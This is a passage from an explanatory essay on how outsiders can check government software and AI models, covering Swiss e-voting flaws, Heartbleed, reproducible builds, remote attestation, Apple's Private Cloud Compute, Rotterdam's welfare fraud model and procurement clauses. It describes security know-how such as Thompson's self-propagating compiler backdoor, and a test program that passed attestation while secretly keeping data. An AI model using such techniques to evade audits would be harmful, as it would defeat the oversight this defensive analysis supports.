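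The version of the attack described above also requires the random numbers that voters' computers used to encrypt the votes being changed, which an attacker could get by infecting those computers. The researchers found another version that someone controlling the last server could carry out without those numbers, but only if the election used a particular number for one candidate and let voters choose several candidates.

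Scytl had commissioned or written plenty of assurance work, including a formal proof of the system's security. That proof rested on the assumption that the shuffle proof was sound, so it could not expose the flaw. Lewis and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone had planted the flaw and thought it looked like the work of well-meaning programmers who had not fully understood a difficult protocol. They added that a saboteur would want it to look that way.

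### From withdrawal to redesign

In its *Media releases*, the Federal Chancellery, which authorises online voting in federal ballots, called the flaw significant on the day the researchers published it and told Swiss Post to prevent others like it. It added that the flaw did not let anyone break into the system. That was true, but a shuffle proof is meant to detect cheating by people who already run the servers and don't need to break in.

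Swiss Post and Scytl said they had fixed the problem by generating the public numbers with a standard method that prevents a trapdoor. But the researchers kept reading and found more weaknesses, including one that let a malicious voting program submit a nonsense vote while showing the voter the confirmation codes she expected. One of the weaknesses was also in the older version, which the cantons were already using. On 29 March the Chancellery announced that Swiss Post's system would not be available for the vote on 19 May. No version was used in the October elections either, and in June the government put off making online voting a regular option.

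Haines and colleagues also found one of the weaknesses in a system that New South Wales had used for a state election, so a Swiss publication rule helped Australian voters. Other governments that bought from the same supplier published nothing, and the researchers therefore could not say whether elections there were at risk.

In 2021 Swiss Post began publishing a redesigned e-voting system and opened a permanent bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report. The government commissioned an independent examination that July. In April 2022 the examiners reported that the system was much better but still needed work, some of it substantial. Also in 2022, the researcher who now leads the bounty's rankings found that an infected USB stick could run an attacker's code. He writes in Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026) that this kind of attack no longer works. Voters in three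 cantons could use the system from June 2023, four years after the earlier version was withdrawn.

### The votes of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the government renewed the licences of four cantons until June 2027, still for a limited share of voters. Swiss Post also holds regular public attack tests on a copy of the system. In July 2026, visitors from 5,479 internet addresses took part, up from 2,600 the year before, according to Inside IT's *Hacker finden keine Lücke im E-Voting der Post* (2026). They sent 85 reports, and Swiss Post confirmed six. The most serious could have made the voting server unavailable but did not threaten the votes. Swiss Post paid about 38,000 francs in all.

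The number of addresses is a poor measure of inspection, since many visitors probably only looked around. The confirmed flaws are better evidence, although Swiss Post decided which reports to confirm. The test also couldn't cover everything that happens in a canton's own offices, where the system failed.

On 5 March 2026, three days before a national vote, the canton of Basel-Stadt warned that it might not be able to decrypt its online votes. Officials had three USB sticks and the correct code, but none of the sticks worked, Swissinfo reported. The canton never counted the 2,048 votes, which were too few to change the federal results.

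The published code helped an outsider, Reversemode, narrow down what had gone wrong. He compared official statements with the code and specification and worked out that the sticks probably held the election board's passwords, from which the system derives its decryption key. The program deletes the passwords after setting up the election, so there would have been no copy to recover. He suspects sabotage because he does not believe three sticks could fail together by chance. This is speculation, since sticks of the same make, prepared in the same way, could also share a fault.

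The authorities stressed that Swiss Post's system was unaffected. Michael Hermann, a political scientist, told Swissinfo that a voting system should be secure enough to make such human errors impossible. No system can meet that standard, but he is right to treat the sticks as part of the voting system. A voter can lose a ballot through faulty software or through mishandled sticks at the canton's offices, and a review of the code alone will find only the software faults.

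Basel-Stadt suspended its trials, and its government accepted a voter's complaint that it had violated her political rights. St Gallen, Graubünden and Thurgau had to review their own procedures before the Chancellery authorised them for the June vote. By 29 November five cantons were offering online voting, and all plan to expand it, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026). In Neuchâtel, which took part for the first time since 2019, 9,755 people voted online. Inside IT's *Genf will E-Voting-Versuche wieder aufnehmen* (2026) reports that Geneva also wants to resume trials, using Swiss Post's system instead of its own. All the cantons now running trials use that system, so a canton that is unhappy with it can stop online voting but can't easily switch to a competitor.

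### Heartbleed and the missing readers

Supporters of open code often quote the maxim "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which the programmer Eric Raymond named after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. The best-known counterexample is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic.

OpenSSL let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message to repeat. The sender also stated the message's length, but OpenSSL did not check it. An attacker could send a few letters and state a length of 64,000. The server would send back those letters along with whatever came next in its memory, which might include passwords or its secret encryption key.

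The flawed code had been public since March 2012, and an OpenSSL developer had reviewed the change before accepting it. Nobody reported the flaw until spring 2014, when a Google engineer and a Finnish security firm found it independently. At the time, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Thousands of companies relied on OpenSSL, and each could assume that somebody else was checking it.

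Heartbleed shows that code does not attract readers just because it is important. OpenSSL was far more widely used than any benefits system and was written in a language that millions of programmers know, so a module for calculating Swiss farm subsidies will interest fewer people. Heartbleed does not show that closed code is safer, because outsiders did eventually find the flaw and anyone could verify the repair.

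Figures on government code usually cover what agencies publish but not who reads it. The Swiss catalogue lists each entry's owner, licence and version, but no outside reviews. Counting downloads and copies would not show who has read the code, since a developer may reuse a component to avoid having to study it. Agencies could record how many outsiders reported a fault, how many reports were correct and how long the repairs took. Swiss Post has test results close to this because it runs a programme that generates them.

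AI has made searching for flaws much cheaper. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, concluded a contest in which AI systems found and repaired flaws in open-source programs without human help. The systems found 18 real flaws in addition to those the organisers had planted, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Models have improved greatly since then. An agency, a journalist or a claimants' group could now afford a search that once required a specialist firm, if the code is public.

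Someone still has to judge which reports are valid. Swiss Post's staff rejected 79 of the 85 they received in 2026, and easier searching may bring in many more, both valid and invalid. The Swiss purchasing office tells agencies to settle in the tender who will receive, assess and act on such reports. AI reviewers will also struggle with undocumented rules, because a benefit rule that looks odd may be required by law, whereas a missing length check is a fault in any program.

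### Why inspection worked in Switzerland

Expert interest was the main reason the flaw in Swiss Post's voting system was found in 2019. Verifiable voting is an established research field with its own conferences, and a flaw in a national voting system makes a good paper. Swiss Post had also claimed that nobody could alter votes and still produce a valid proof, so one proof that passed verification despite altered votes was enough to refute it. Few government programs can be checked against such an exact standard. If a benefits system rejects 8% of claims, for example, someone reading the code cannot tell whether the right figure is 6% or 10%.

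Money probably mattered less at first. Lewis and her colleagues had not joined the official test, so its rewards can't have motivated their work. Payment has become more important as the system has improved and the famous flaws have gone. The 2026 rewards average about 6,300 francs per confirmed flaw but only about 450 per report, which is poor pay for an expert who isn't sure of finding anything. In the government's own examinations, the examiners are paid whether or not they find a flaw. An agency will usually have to pay for inspection this way if its software is dull but important.

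The findings led to repairs because the authorities had the legal power to suspend the system. The Chancellery authorises online voting for federal ballots, and cantonal licences expire, so Swiss Post needs repeated permission to continue. Without the threat of suspension, the company could have fixed one flaw, disputed the others and run the May vote. The law also required Swiss Post to show its code, although the researchers relied on a leak to avoid the confidentiality terms.

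Suspending the online system also caused little disruption, because Swiss voters could still vote by post or at a polling station. The government could therefore keep it switched off for four years. A ministry that pays benefits through a single computer system cannot do that, and its vendor is aware of this. The ministry would need a fallback, such as the previous version of the software or caseworkers who can decide urgent claims by hand.

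A ministry can also give outsiders a claim to disprove. If the sewage contract sets a limit on missed outbreaks in small towns, and the ministry publishes the readings and hospital figures along with the code, the doctor can show that the model has failed without needing to understand how it works.

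## Checking that the published design is the system in use

Suppose the doctor runs last winter's sewage readings through the published model, and it raises an alarm for a date two weeks before her hospital filled up. The ministry's system never raised one. Most likely, the ministry was not running the model the firm published.

A vendor might deliberately publish a design that differs from the system in use, to hide an embarrassing change, but neglect is probably a more common cause. For example, an engineer might fix an urgent fault on the live server and forget to copy the fix to the public version.

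Even if the ministry runs exactly the published program, something around it may have changed:

| Change | Why a reader of the code would miss it |
|---|---|
| The firm raises the alarm threshold from 300 to 450 | The program reads the threshold from a separate settings file |
| The firm retrains the model on city data | The same program loads a different file of parameters |
| Another program drops readings from small towns | The readings never reach the published program |
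| The factory fits a cheaper filter in the sensors | The code treats a weak reading as clean water |

### From source code to a running machine

Engineers have a chain of checks for the software part of this problem:

1. The vendor publishes the source code, settings, model file and build instructions.
2. Independent builders compile the source themselves.
3. They compare the fingerprint of their program with the fingerprint of the vendor's.
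4. The vendor enters the fingerprint of every release in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
5. The running machine sends out a signed fingerprint of its own software, which anyone can look up in the log.

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short number that a standard formula produces from a file. If one character of the file changes, the fingerprint changes completely, so two people can check that their copies of a large file match by reading each other a line of digits.

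Compiling the published source and comparing the result with the program in use is usually inconclusive, because two people who compile the same source tend to get slightly different files. The compiler records details such as the time and folder names. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) lists these among the common harmless causes of a mismatch, along with the order in which the computer reads its files. A reproducible build removes these causes, so anyone with the same source, instructions and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program.

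### Two builders compare fingerprints

Suppose a compiled warning program consists of three numbers: its compile time in minutes past the hour, the alarm threshold and the detection limit. A toy fingerprint multiplies the first number by 31, adds the second, and keeps the remainder after division by 997. It then multiplies that remainder by 31, adds the third number, and again keeps the remainder after division by 997.

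A university compiles the published source at minute 17, with a threshold of 300 and a detection limit of 50. It calculates 17 × 31 + 300 = 827, then 827 × 31 + 50 = 25,687, which leaves a remainder of 762. The vendor compiled the ministry's copy at minute 42.

| Copy | Threshold | Fingerprint | Fingerprint with the minute set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University's | 300 | 762 | 377 |
| Vendor's, if honest | 300 | 859 | 377 |
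| Vendor's, if altered | 450 | 524 | 42 |

If the university gets 762 and the ministry's copy gives 859 or 524, the mismatch proves that the files differ, but not whether the vendor changed the threshold or just compiled at another time. Once both builders set the minute to zero, compile time no longer affects the number, and only the altered copy fails to match.

Even then, the university can't be sure who is to blame. It may have used a different compiler version, or an intruder may have changed the file on the ministry's server without the vendor's knowledge. Somebody has to compare the two files piece by piece, and free tools exist for this.

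A match is much better evidence, because it shows that the published source produces the ministry's copy, although 300 may still be a bad threshold. The toy formula is too weak to show this, because a cheat who raised the threshold to 450 could also set the detection limit to 385 and get 377 again. A widely used real formula has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, a number with 78 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same result.

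Large software projects already work this way. In May 2026, Debian, a free operating system, began blocking new packages that its servers cannot reproduce (Gevers, 2026, *Re: bits from the release team*). The release team allows exceptions. Borisov, in *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, reports that more than 98% of builds were reproducible on every type of processor. Gevers also stressed that the test that matters to users is whether an outsider can rebuild the files in actual use, not whether the source would compile identically under laboratory conditions.

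Someone still has to rebuild the software to check it. F-Droid, a store for free Android apps, has run a separate server since 2018 that rebuilds apps after publication and posts the results, according to *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026). *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that reproducible builds bring users no benefit without independent verifiers, and that very few such verifiers exist.

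### The log and the signed measurement

Fingerprints are little use if the vendor can later delete a release it wants to hide from its list. An append-only log exposes such deletions because each new entry includes a fingerprint of everything before it. Changing or deleting an old entry changes every later fingerprint, and anyone who saved an earlier copy of those fingerprints will notice the difference. Most logs use a branching version of this idea, called a Merkle tree, which lets a reader check one entry without downloading the rest.

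The operator of a log could still show one version to auditors and another to hospitals. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains that catching this requires readers to compare what they see or independent witnesses to monitor the log. The vendor also has to enter every release, and a log alone cannot ensure that it does.

Remote attestation lets an outsider check that a server is running software recorded in the log. When the server starts, a protected part of its processor takes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the software being loaded. The outsider sends the server a new random number, and the processor signs a report containing that number and the measurement, using a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new. The outsider then confirms that the signature comes from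 a genuine chip and looks for the measurement in the log.

Without a reproducible build, she would learn that the machine runs some fixed piece of software but not which one, as *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out. The measurement also covers only what the machine loaded at the start. If the warning program later fetches its threshold from a database, the firm can raise the threshold without changing the measurement. A genuine chip will also sign the measurement of a program with a back door, because the measurement is "identity, not behavior", as *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) puts it in its guide to one maker's technology.

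The chips also have weaknesses. Asad and his co-authors write that researchers have extracted secrets from one early generation, which let them forge reports. In 2025 other researchers disclosed practical attacks on newer designs. Those attacks require physical access to the machine, and according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a lasting fix requires changes to the hardware.

Chip makers generally do not promise that their chips will resist such attacks, and trust whoever houses the machine not to attempt them. That trust is reasonable for a company renting space in a guarded data centre, but it is a poor basis for public oversight if the vendor houses its own servers, because the vendor is the party the public wants to check.

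### A back door that is not in the source

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a way to defeat any review of source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, began with a compiler that adds a secret password to the Unix login program when compiling it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he added a second trick. When the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both tricks into the new compiler. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it and deletes the tricks from the source. Each new compiler built from the clean source still contains the back door.

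A compiler like this could recognise the sewage program and replace 300 with 450. If the university and the vendor both used the same corrupted compiler, their fingerprints would match. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) gives the same warning about builders who share a compiler. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick could work in a processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to find.

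Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a reply from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. Suppose someone suspects compiler A, which its makers say they built by having it compile its own source. The test needs that source and an unrelated compiler, T:

1. Compile A's source with T. Call the result B. B's file looks nothing like A's, because T translates in its own way, but B should behave as A's source prescribes.
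2. Compile A's source again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If A matches its source, A and C both result from compiling that source with a compiler that follows it, so they are identical. If A has a back door, C lacks it because T would not have inserted it, and the files differ. T may be slow, or may even contain back doors of its own, as long as they don't affect this test. An attacker would have to corrupt both A and T in the same way to escape detection.

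Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions, one of which is that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. He also tried it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler in industrial use, and a deliberately corrupted compiler, which the test exposed. The test shows only that a compiler matches its source, so somebody still has to read that source for malicious code. The test also requires good records of how the compiler was built. Distributors don't always record this exactly, so Wheeler struggled to re-create the GCC that came with one version of Linux, even with help from the company behind it.

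Thompson's conclusion is therefore too strong for compilers. People don't have to write all their own software if they can find two compilers that the same attacker is unlikely to have tampered with.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The most ambitious public use of these checks is to protect privacy on a consumer service. When an iPhone can't run an AI task itself, it sends the request to Apple's servers, where the data has to be readable while the model processes it. Apple promises to delete the data afterwards and says even its own staff cannot see it.

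Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, explains how outsiders can check that its servers run the published software. Apple records a measurement of all the software on these servers in an append-only log. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose signed measurements match the log can read it. Apple promised to publish the compiled software within 90 days of each log entry, along with tools for running it on a Mac. It also pays researchers for important findings. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), Google's Private AI Compute is hard to verify because neither its source nor its compiled software is available.

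Apple publishes only part of the source code for Private Cloud Compute, and outsiders can't reproduce the builds. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, had to reverse-engineer the phone's software to learn what it did, and confirmed that it follows Apple's protocol. They also blanked out the signature on one of a phone's access tokens, and the service still accepted the request. Apple's published source contains a check that should have rejected it, but the check seems to be switched off.

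The researchers used black-box testing to find that Apple's live service did not match its published source, so anyone who relied on that source would have been wrong about the running service. The flaw was minor, since an attacker would still need another valid token. Apple clarified its documentation and left the checks unchanged.

An approved program can also secretly keep users' data. For *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a small imitation of such a service, with two programs listed in its log. Each processed 27 photographs, passed every check and returned identical pictures. But one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data per photograph, from which the researchers could reconstruct a small version of the image almost perfectly. They had put this program in the log themselves, and they found no evidence that Apple secretly keeps data this way. The automatic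 checks could not detect the problem, though an expert who examined the program might well have caught it.

Users therefore still have to trust Apple a great deal, because it designs the chips, certifies the servers' keys, approves the software and writes the phone software that does the checking. In *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), the outside auditor Ernst & Young found that Apple's controls on admitting servers were effective over the year to April 2026. The audit did not cover the integrity of the AI services, or physical security at data centres that other companies run. The public may read the report only if they agree not to rely on it.

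In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most sensitive components there must pass checks rooted in hardware from at least two independent makers, so corrupting one maker should not be enough to defeat the checks. Apple alone still approves the software. Apple also said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

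### Sensors and chips

Hardware has no equivalent of a software fingerprint, because an engineer can't copy a sensor or a chip and compare every bit as she can with a program on a server. Wheeler considered applying his test to chips and found it much harder. It would require an electron microscope or similar equipment, and an exact comparison would raise false alarms because real chips have tiny defects. Chip designers may not know the final layout either, because manufacturers adjust it and the manufacturers' contracts can forbid designers to see the changes.

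A successful test also covers only the unit tested. Suppose the ministry has 200 sensors, and the four in the doctor's district have the cheaper filter. If inspectors open ten at random, they have only a 19% chance of picking at least one of the four, and they would have to open 87 to have a 90% chance. Apple photographs the components of every server before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors later checks at the data centre. A ministry buying 200 sensors is unlikely to get the same access to a factory.

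The ministry would do better to test what the sensors do. It could feed every unit a sample with a known amount of virus, which would expose a weak filter without anyone opening the case. But a device could be built to perform well only during tests, like the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. The ministry should therefore slip known samples in among the ordinary sewage on days the vendor can't predict.

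### What a buyer can put in the contract

An agency that runs its own servers can avoid much of the comparison. It can require the vendor to deliver the source, build instructions and exact tool versions, pay an independent firm to compile the program, and install that firm's copy. Debian's results suggest that vendors could meet this requirement for most ordinary software, though old systems with lost build records would take work. Wheeler notes that trusted organisations could also check closed programs and publish the fingerprints. The public would then know that the program matches some source code, but not what that code contains.

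The contract can require the vendor to publish a fingerprint of each new program, settings file and model before it goes live, which costs very little. One or two universities can keep copies of the list so that nobody can rewrite it unnoticed. Urgent security repairs can't wait for this, so the contract might give the vendor a day after each one to publish its fingerprint.

If the agency stores the inputs to its decisions, anyone with access to them can also rerun the decisions on the published program and check whether the answers match. Sewage readings are harmless enough to publish, so the doctor could do this herself. Benefit claims are private, but an auditor could rerun a random sample. If an altered program decides 1% of claims differently, rerunning 300 claims has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of exposing at least one. This check requires a program that always gives the same answer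 to the same input, which many hosted AI models do not. It also won't reveal a program that secretly keeps data but gives the same answers. In online voting, a sound shuffle proof of the kind Swiss Post needed can show that a server did not alter the votes, whichever program it ran.

Remote attestation is worth the expense mainly when a vendor or cloud company runs the system and the data is sensitive. The agency has to be able to check the signed reports itself. *SoK* (2025), a survey of cloud services, found that most still make customers rely on the provider for part of this check, even though the provider is the party being checked. The contract should also require someone other than the vendor to house the machines. Small agencies will rarely have the staff for any of this, and few agencies of any size could carry out diverse double-compiling. A national cybersecurity office could test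 the handful of compilers that agencies use and publish their fingerprints.

For hardware, the most useful contract clause lets the agency remove any installed unit without notice and test it, and makes the vendor pay for replacements if the unit fails.

The contract must also specify what happens after a mismatch. Because many mismatches have innocent causes, an automatic fine would push vendors to dispute even trivial differences, such as timestamps. A better clause would give the vendor a few working days to explain the difference and reproduce the installed version in front of the independent builder. It would penalize only a vendor that can't do so, or that put a release into service without logging it.

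## AI models: published weights, disclosure forms and confidential audits

A matching fingerprint can prove that a ministry runs the published file. But if the file is an AI model, a reader can learn very little by opening it. Programmers write ordinary software as rules, such as "raise the alarm above 300 copies per litre". An AI model's behaviour comes from its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that a training program adjusts until the model's answers fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule the model follows, and the firm that trained it may not know it.

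### A rule hidden in eight numbers

Suppose the sewage firm trains a very small model on past outbreaks. The model takes the reading r, in hundreds of copies per litre, and the district's population t, in hundreds of thousands. It then does three sums:

1. A = r − 2, or zero if the result is negative.
2. B = r + t − 4, or zero if the result is negative.
3. Score = 2B − A. A score above zero raises the alarm.

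The parameters are 1, 0 and −2 for A, 1, 1 and −4 for B, and 2 and −1 for the score. They don't look unfair to small towns, but running the model shows that they are:

| Reading (copies per litre) | City of 200,000 | Town of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0 (alarm) | −1.0 (no alarm) |
| 500 | 3.0 (alarm) | −0.6 (no alarm) |
| 600 | 4.0 (alarm) | 0.4 (alarm) |

The city gets an alarm above 200 copies and the town only above 560. The model has just eight parameters, so anyone who remembers school algebra can work this out on paper. Large language models have billions of parameters, and researchers can trace parts of what they compute but cannot translate a whole model into rules. Inspecting one therefore mostly means running it on well-chosen cases.

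Anyone who has a model's weights can test it on their own computer, as often as they like and without the vendor's permission. If the vendor hosts the model and keeps the weights, it can limit the questions, forbid testing in its terms of service or replace the model overnight.

### What each published item is good for

Firms call a model "open" after publishing very different things:

| Published item | What an outsider can do with it | What it leaves unknown |
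|---|---|---|
| Weights, with code to run them | Test the model on any case, change it, move it to another host | Which examples it learned from |
| Training code | See what the developers rewarded and what data they filtered out | What the filtered data contained |
| Training data | Look for missing groups, wrong labels and test questions that leaked in | How the model behaves on new cases |
| Test results | Compare the vendor's claims with the agency's needs | Whether the vendor left out bad results |

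The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its *Open Source AI Definition* in October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights, the full code for training and running the model, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't have to release the data itself, but they must say where all of it came from and how they processed it, and list whatever others can download or buy.

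Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, objected that nobody can fully study or change a model without its training data. The initiative replied that some data, such as patient records, cannot lawfully be shared, and that a stricter rule would exclude nearly every useful model. The Free Software Foundation said a free AI system needs free training data, but that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold medical records. In that case, it said, the system is not free, but using it might still be excusable.

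For public oversight, the critics have the stronger case that inspectors need the training data, but the initiative is right that agencies cannot always publish it. A benefits model, for example, learns from claimants' files. An agency can let vetted researchers examine those files in a secure room, which gives the public some of the benefit of publishing them. A vendor's description of the files is a weaker substitute because the vendor may not have noticed what is wrong with them.

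The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy through, has sided with the critics on terminology. Its new AI contract clause reserves the term "fully open model" for models whose code, parameters, and training, validation and testing datasets are all public, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A model with public parameters but no public training code or data is "open-weight".

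### Apertus

Apertus, a large Swiss model, comes close to the stricter standard. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) in more than a thousand languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. They published the weights, the training code, copies of the model saved during training, and tools for reassembling the training data from public sources. They excluded text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even if the text had been collected before the opt-out.

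A Romansh speaker can check how much of Apertus's training data is in Romansh, and a researcher who suspects that the model was trained on a test's answers can search the data for them. Few outsiders can retrain the model, because training the larger version took thousands of specialised chips.

Apertus's documents would not describe a benefits chatbot built on the model. The agency or its contractor would add instructions, official leaflets and perhaps a filter on the answers. The agency would have to publish these additions separately, because if the chatbot gave wrong advice about widows' allowances, the fault might well be in an outdated leaflet.

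Requiring openness also means using less capable models. The strongest models are closed, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) puts the best open-weight models some months behind them. Models whose training data is also published, such as Apertus, are further behind. A few months' delay matters little for sorting letters or summarising case files, and an agency that holds the weights can keep one tested version for years. The delay matters more for defending a government network against attackers who use the newest models.

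For many of the decisions people complain about, requiring published weights would not rule out a better model. Models that score welfare claimants, or match jobseekers with vacancies as one in Galicia does, are usually small and made for one task. No secret frontier model does these jobs better, so the reasons for keeping the small models closed must be something other than performance.

### The Rotterdam fraud model

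Between 2017 and 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by how likely they were to be breaking the rules, and investigated those with high scores. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city developed it further. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED, showed what the model had learned.

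Lighthouse had asked to see similar systems in several European countries and was mostly refused. Rotterdam supplied its system's source code, the list of 315 inputs and, after more than a year of requests, the model file. The city also accidentally released the training data, which came from 12,707 earlier investigations and was embedded in charts it had sent.

With the file, the reporters could run the model themselves. They scored the people in the training data, changed one characteristic, such as sex, and scored them again. They also built typical profiles, such as a single mother or a recent migrant, and added characteristics one by one. Being a woman, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch each tended to raise the score. The effects added up, so a young mother with weak Dutch could rank near the top without any sign that she had broken a rule. The model used the existence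 of a caseworker's written comment but not its content, so praise could count against a claimant as much as criticism.

The list of 315 inputs had already shown that the model used gender and language, but not whether each input raised or lowered the score. The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and the same answer could raise one person's score and lower another's depending on the questions before it. The source code contained the procedure for building the trees but not the trees themselves. A truthful description from the city would also have left out how each input affected the score, since officials could only describe what they knew.

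The training data covered people the city had already chosen to investigate, who may differ from the rest, so the reporters' results are better evidence of how the model treats a given person than of how many people it treated unfairly. The city's own audit office had warned of possible bias in 2021, and Rotterdam had suspended the model that year, so the reporters' work could not force a correction to a running system. But it showed the public the direction and rough size of a bias that the audit office could only describe as a risk. Rotterdam also disclosed more than any other city Lighthouse approached.

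### Asking the vendor to fill in a form

Most buyers never get a model file. Many American cities instead use the AI FactSheet, a questionnaire from the GovAI Coalition, which is a network of more than 600 public bodies. The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for vendors about a product's purpose, training data, performance and governance. The coalition keeps a searchable register of the answers, and vendors must complete a FactSheet to join the coalition.

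Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers independently scored each form from one (little or no relevant information) to three (substantive), using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, and then resolved the differences between their scores.

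The forms scored best on describing a product's purpose, with 16 of the 39 earning the top score. Twenty-two earned the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance. When vendors did give a figure, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing, it was usually unclear what they had tested. No vendor reported a test on public data.

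The interviews help explain this. Vendors saw the register as a way to advertise, and one small firm wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. They also feared that competitors would use public records laws to read their answers. Many could not have answered fully because they build on another company's model and don't know what data it was trained on. Some buyers also had little interest in the details, including a city finance official who didn't care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem.

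Kuehnert and colleagues, sympathetic critics who worked closely with the coalition, conclude that the forms are useful for starting a conversation with a vendor but that the coalition should not certify products based on them. Their conclusion seems right for the current form, but part of the problem is the questions it asks. A vendor can answer "How do you measure performance?" in vague terms. That would be harder if the form asked for the number of test cases, the number of wrong answers and the sources of the cases, and if the agency rejected bids that left those boxes empty.

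Vendors' fear of competitors is a more serious problem for public oversight, because it suggests that they give worse answers when those answers will be published. The coalition holds both public and access-restricted forms, and comparing them would be an easy way to test whether vendors say more in private.

### Correcting a model from the outside

A buyer that cannot inspect a model's internals can still adjust its outputs. For example, if the model flags too many people from one group, the buyer can set a different threshold for that group. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (*Fairness Theatre*, 2026) tested how well such adjustments work, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario.

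The college uses an early warning system, built on a commercial platform, to predict which new students will finish their programmes. Advisers contact those predicted not to finish. The researchers could not experiment on the live system, so they trained a model of the same general type on the college's data and then worked as if they could not see inside it. They tried six published methods for making such predictions fairer. Five used only the model's scores, the students' group membership and, where needed, their actual results. The sixth also trained a stand-in model on the college's data.

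No method can satisfy every idea of fairness when groups really do differ. Suppose 80 of 100 students in one group will finish college and 60 of 100 in another. A perfect model for flagging students who won't finish would flag 20 in the first group and 40 in the second, twice as many. If the college instead flags 30 in each, it must flag at least ten students in the first group who would have finished and miss at least ten in the second who need help.

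Some methods did much worse than this trade-off requires. The table gives the share of students who did not finish but whom the system expected to succeed, so that no adviser would have called them:

| Adjustment | Group | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bias scores", applied to gender | Women | 56% | 84% |
| | Men | 41% | 73% |
| "Bias mitigation", applied to residency | International students | 56% | 77% |
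| | Domestic students | 44% | 44% |

The first adjustment narrowed the gap between women and men from about 15 percentage points to 10. This would look like progress on a dashboard, but the gap narrowed because the model missed far more struggling students of both sexes. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre". The second adjustment went wrong because the program treated the smaller group, international students, as the disadvantaged one. The model already rated them too highly, and the correction raised their ratings further. Another method equalised the groups by flagging about half of all students, but advisers can handle only 8% to 25%.

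The model was a replica, so these percentages are weak evidence about any commercial product. The case for access also has weaknesses. The mistake about group size was in the researchers' version of the methods, and the college could have caught it without the vendor's help. When the researchers identified the disadvantaged group from the observed results, which the college also holds, one of the two misdirected methods helped domestic students as intended. The trade-off between kinds of fairness would remain even if the vendor handed over everything.

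A sealed model does prevent the college from fixing the model itself. The college cannot check whether the model relies on postcodes, drop an input that misleads it or retrain it to predict who would benefit from a call rather than who will drop out. Any buyer in this position should at least count how many people in each group are harmed by each kind of error, before and after an adjustment, and publish the counts.

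### The US government's contract clause

GSA has tried to write this kind of access into its contracts. Its clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", which lets the agency use it before completing formal rulemaking. The clause covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. It would not cover a fraud model made of decision trees, like Rotterdam's.

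Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, picks out the terms that matter most to a buyer:

- *Testing.* The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools.
- *Replacement.* Before withdrawing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor alongside it, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
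- *Notice.* The contractor must report a change that makes answers materially worse or weakens safeguards within seven days of identifying it.
- *Records.* For systems that act in several steps, the contractor must supply a summary of recorded steps, sources and choices of model. The clause itself warns that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

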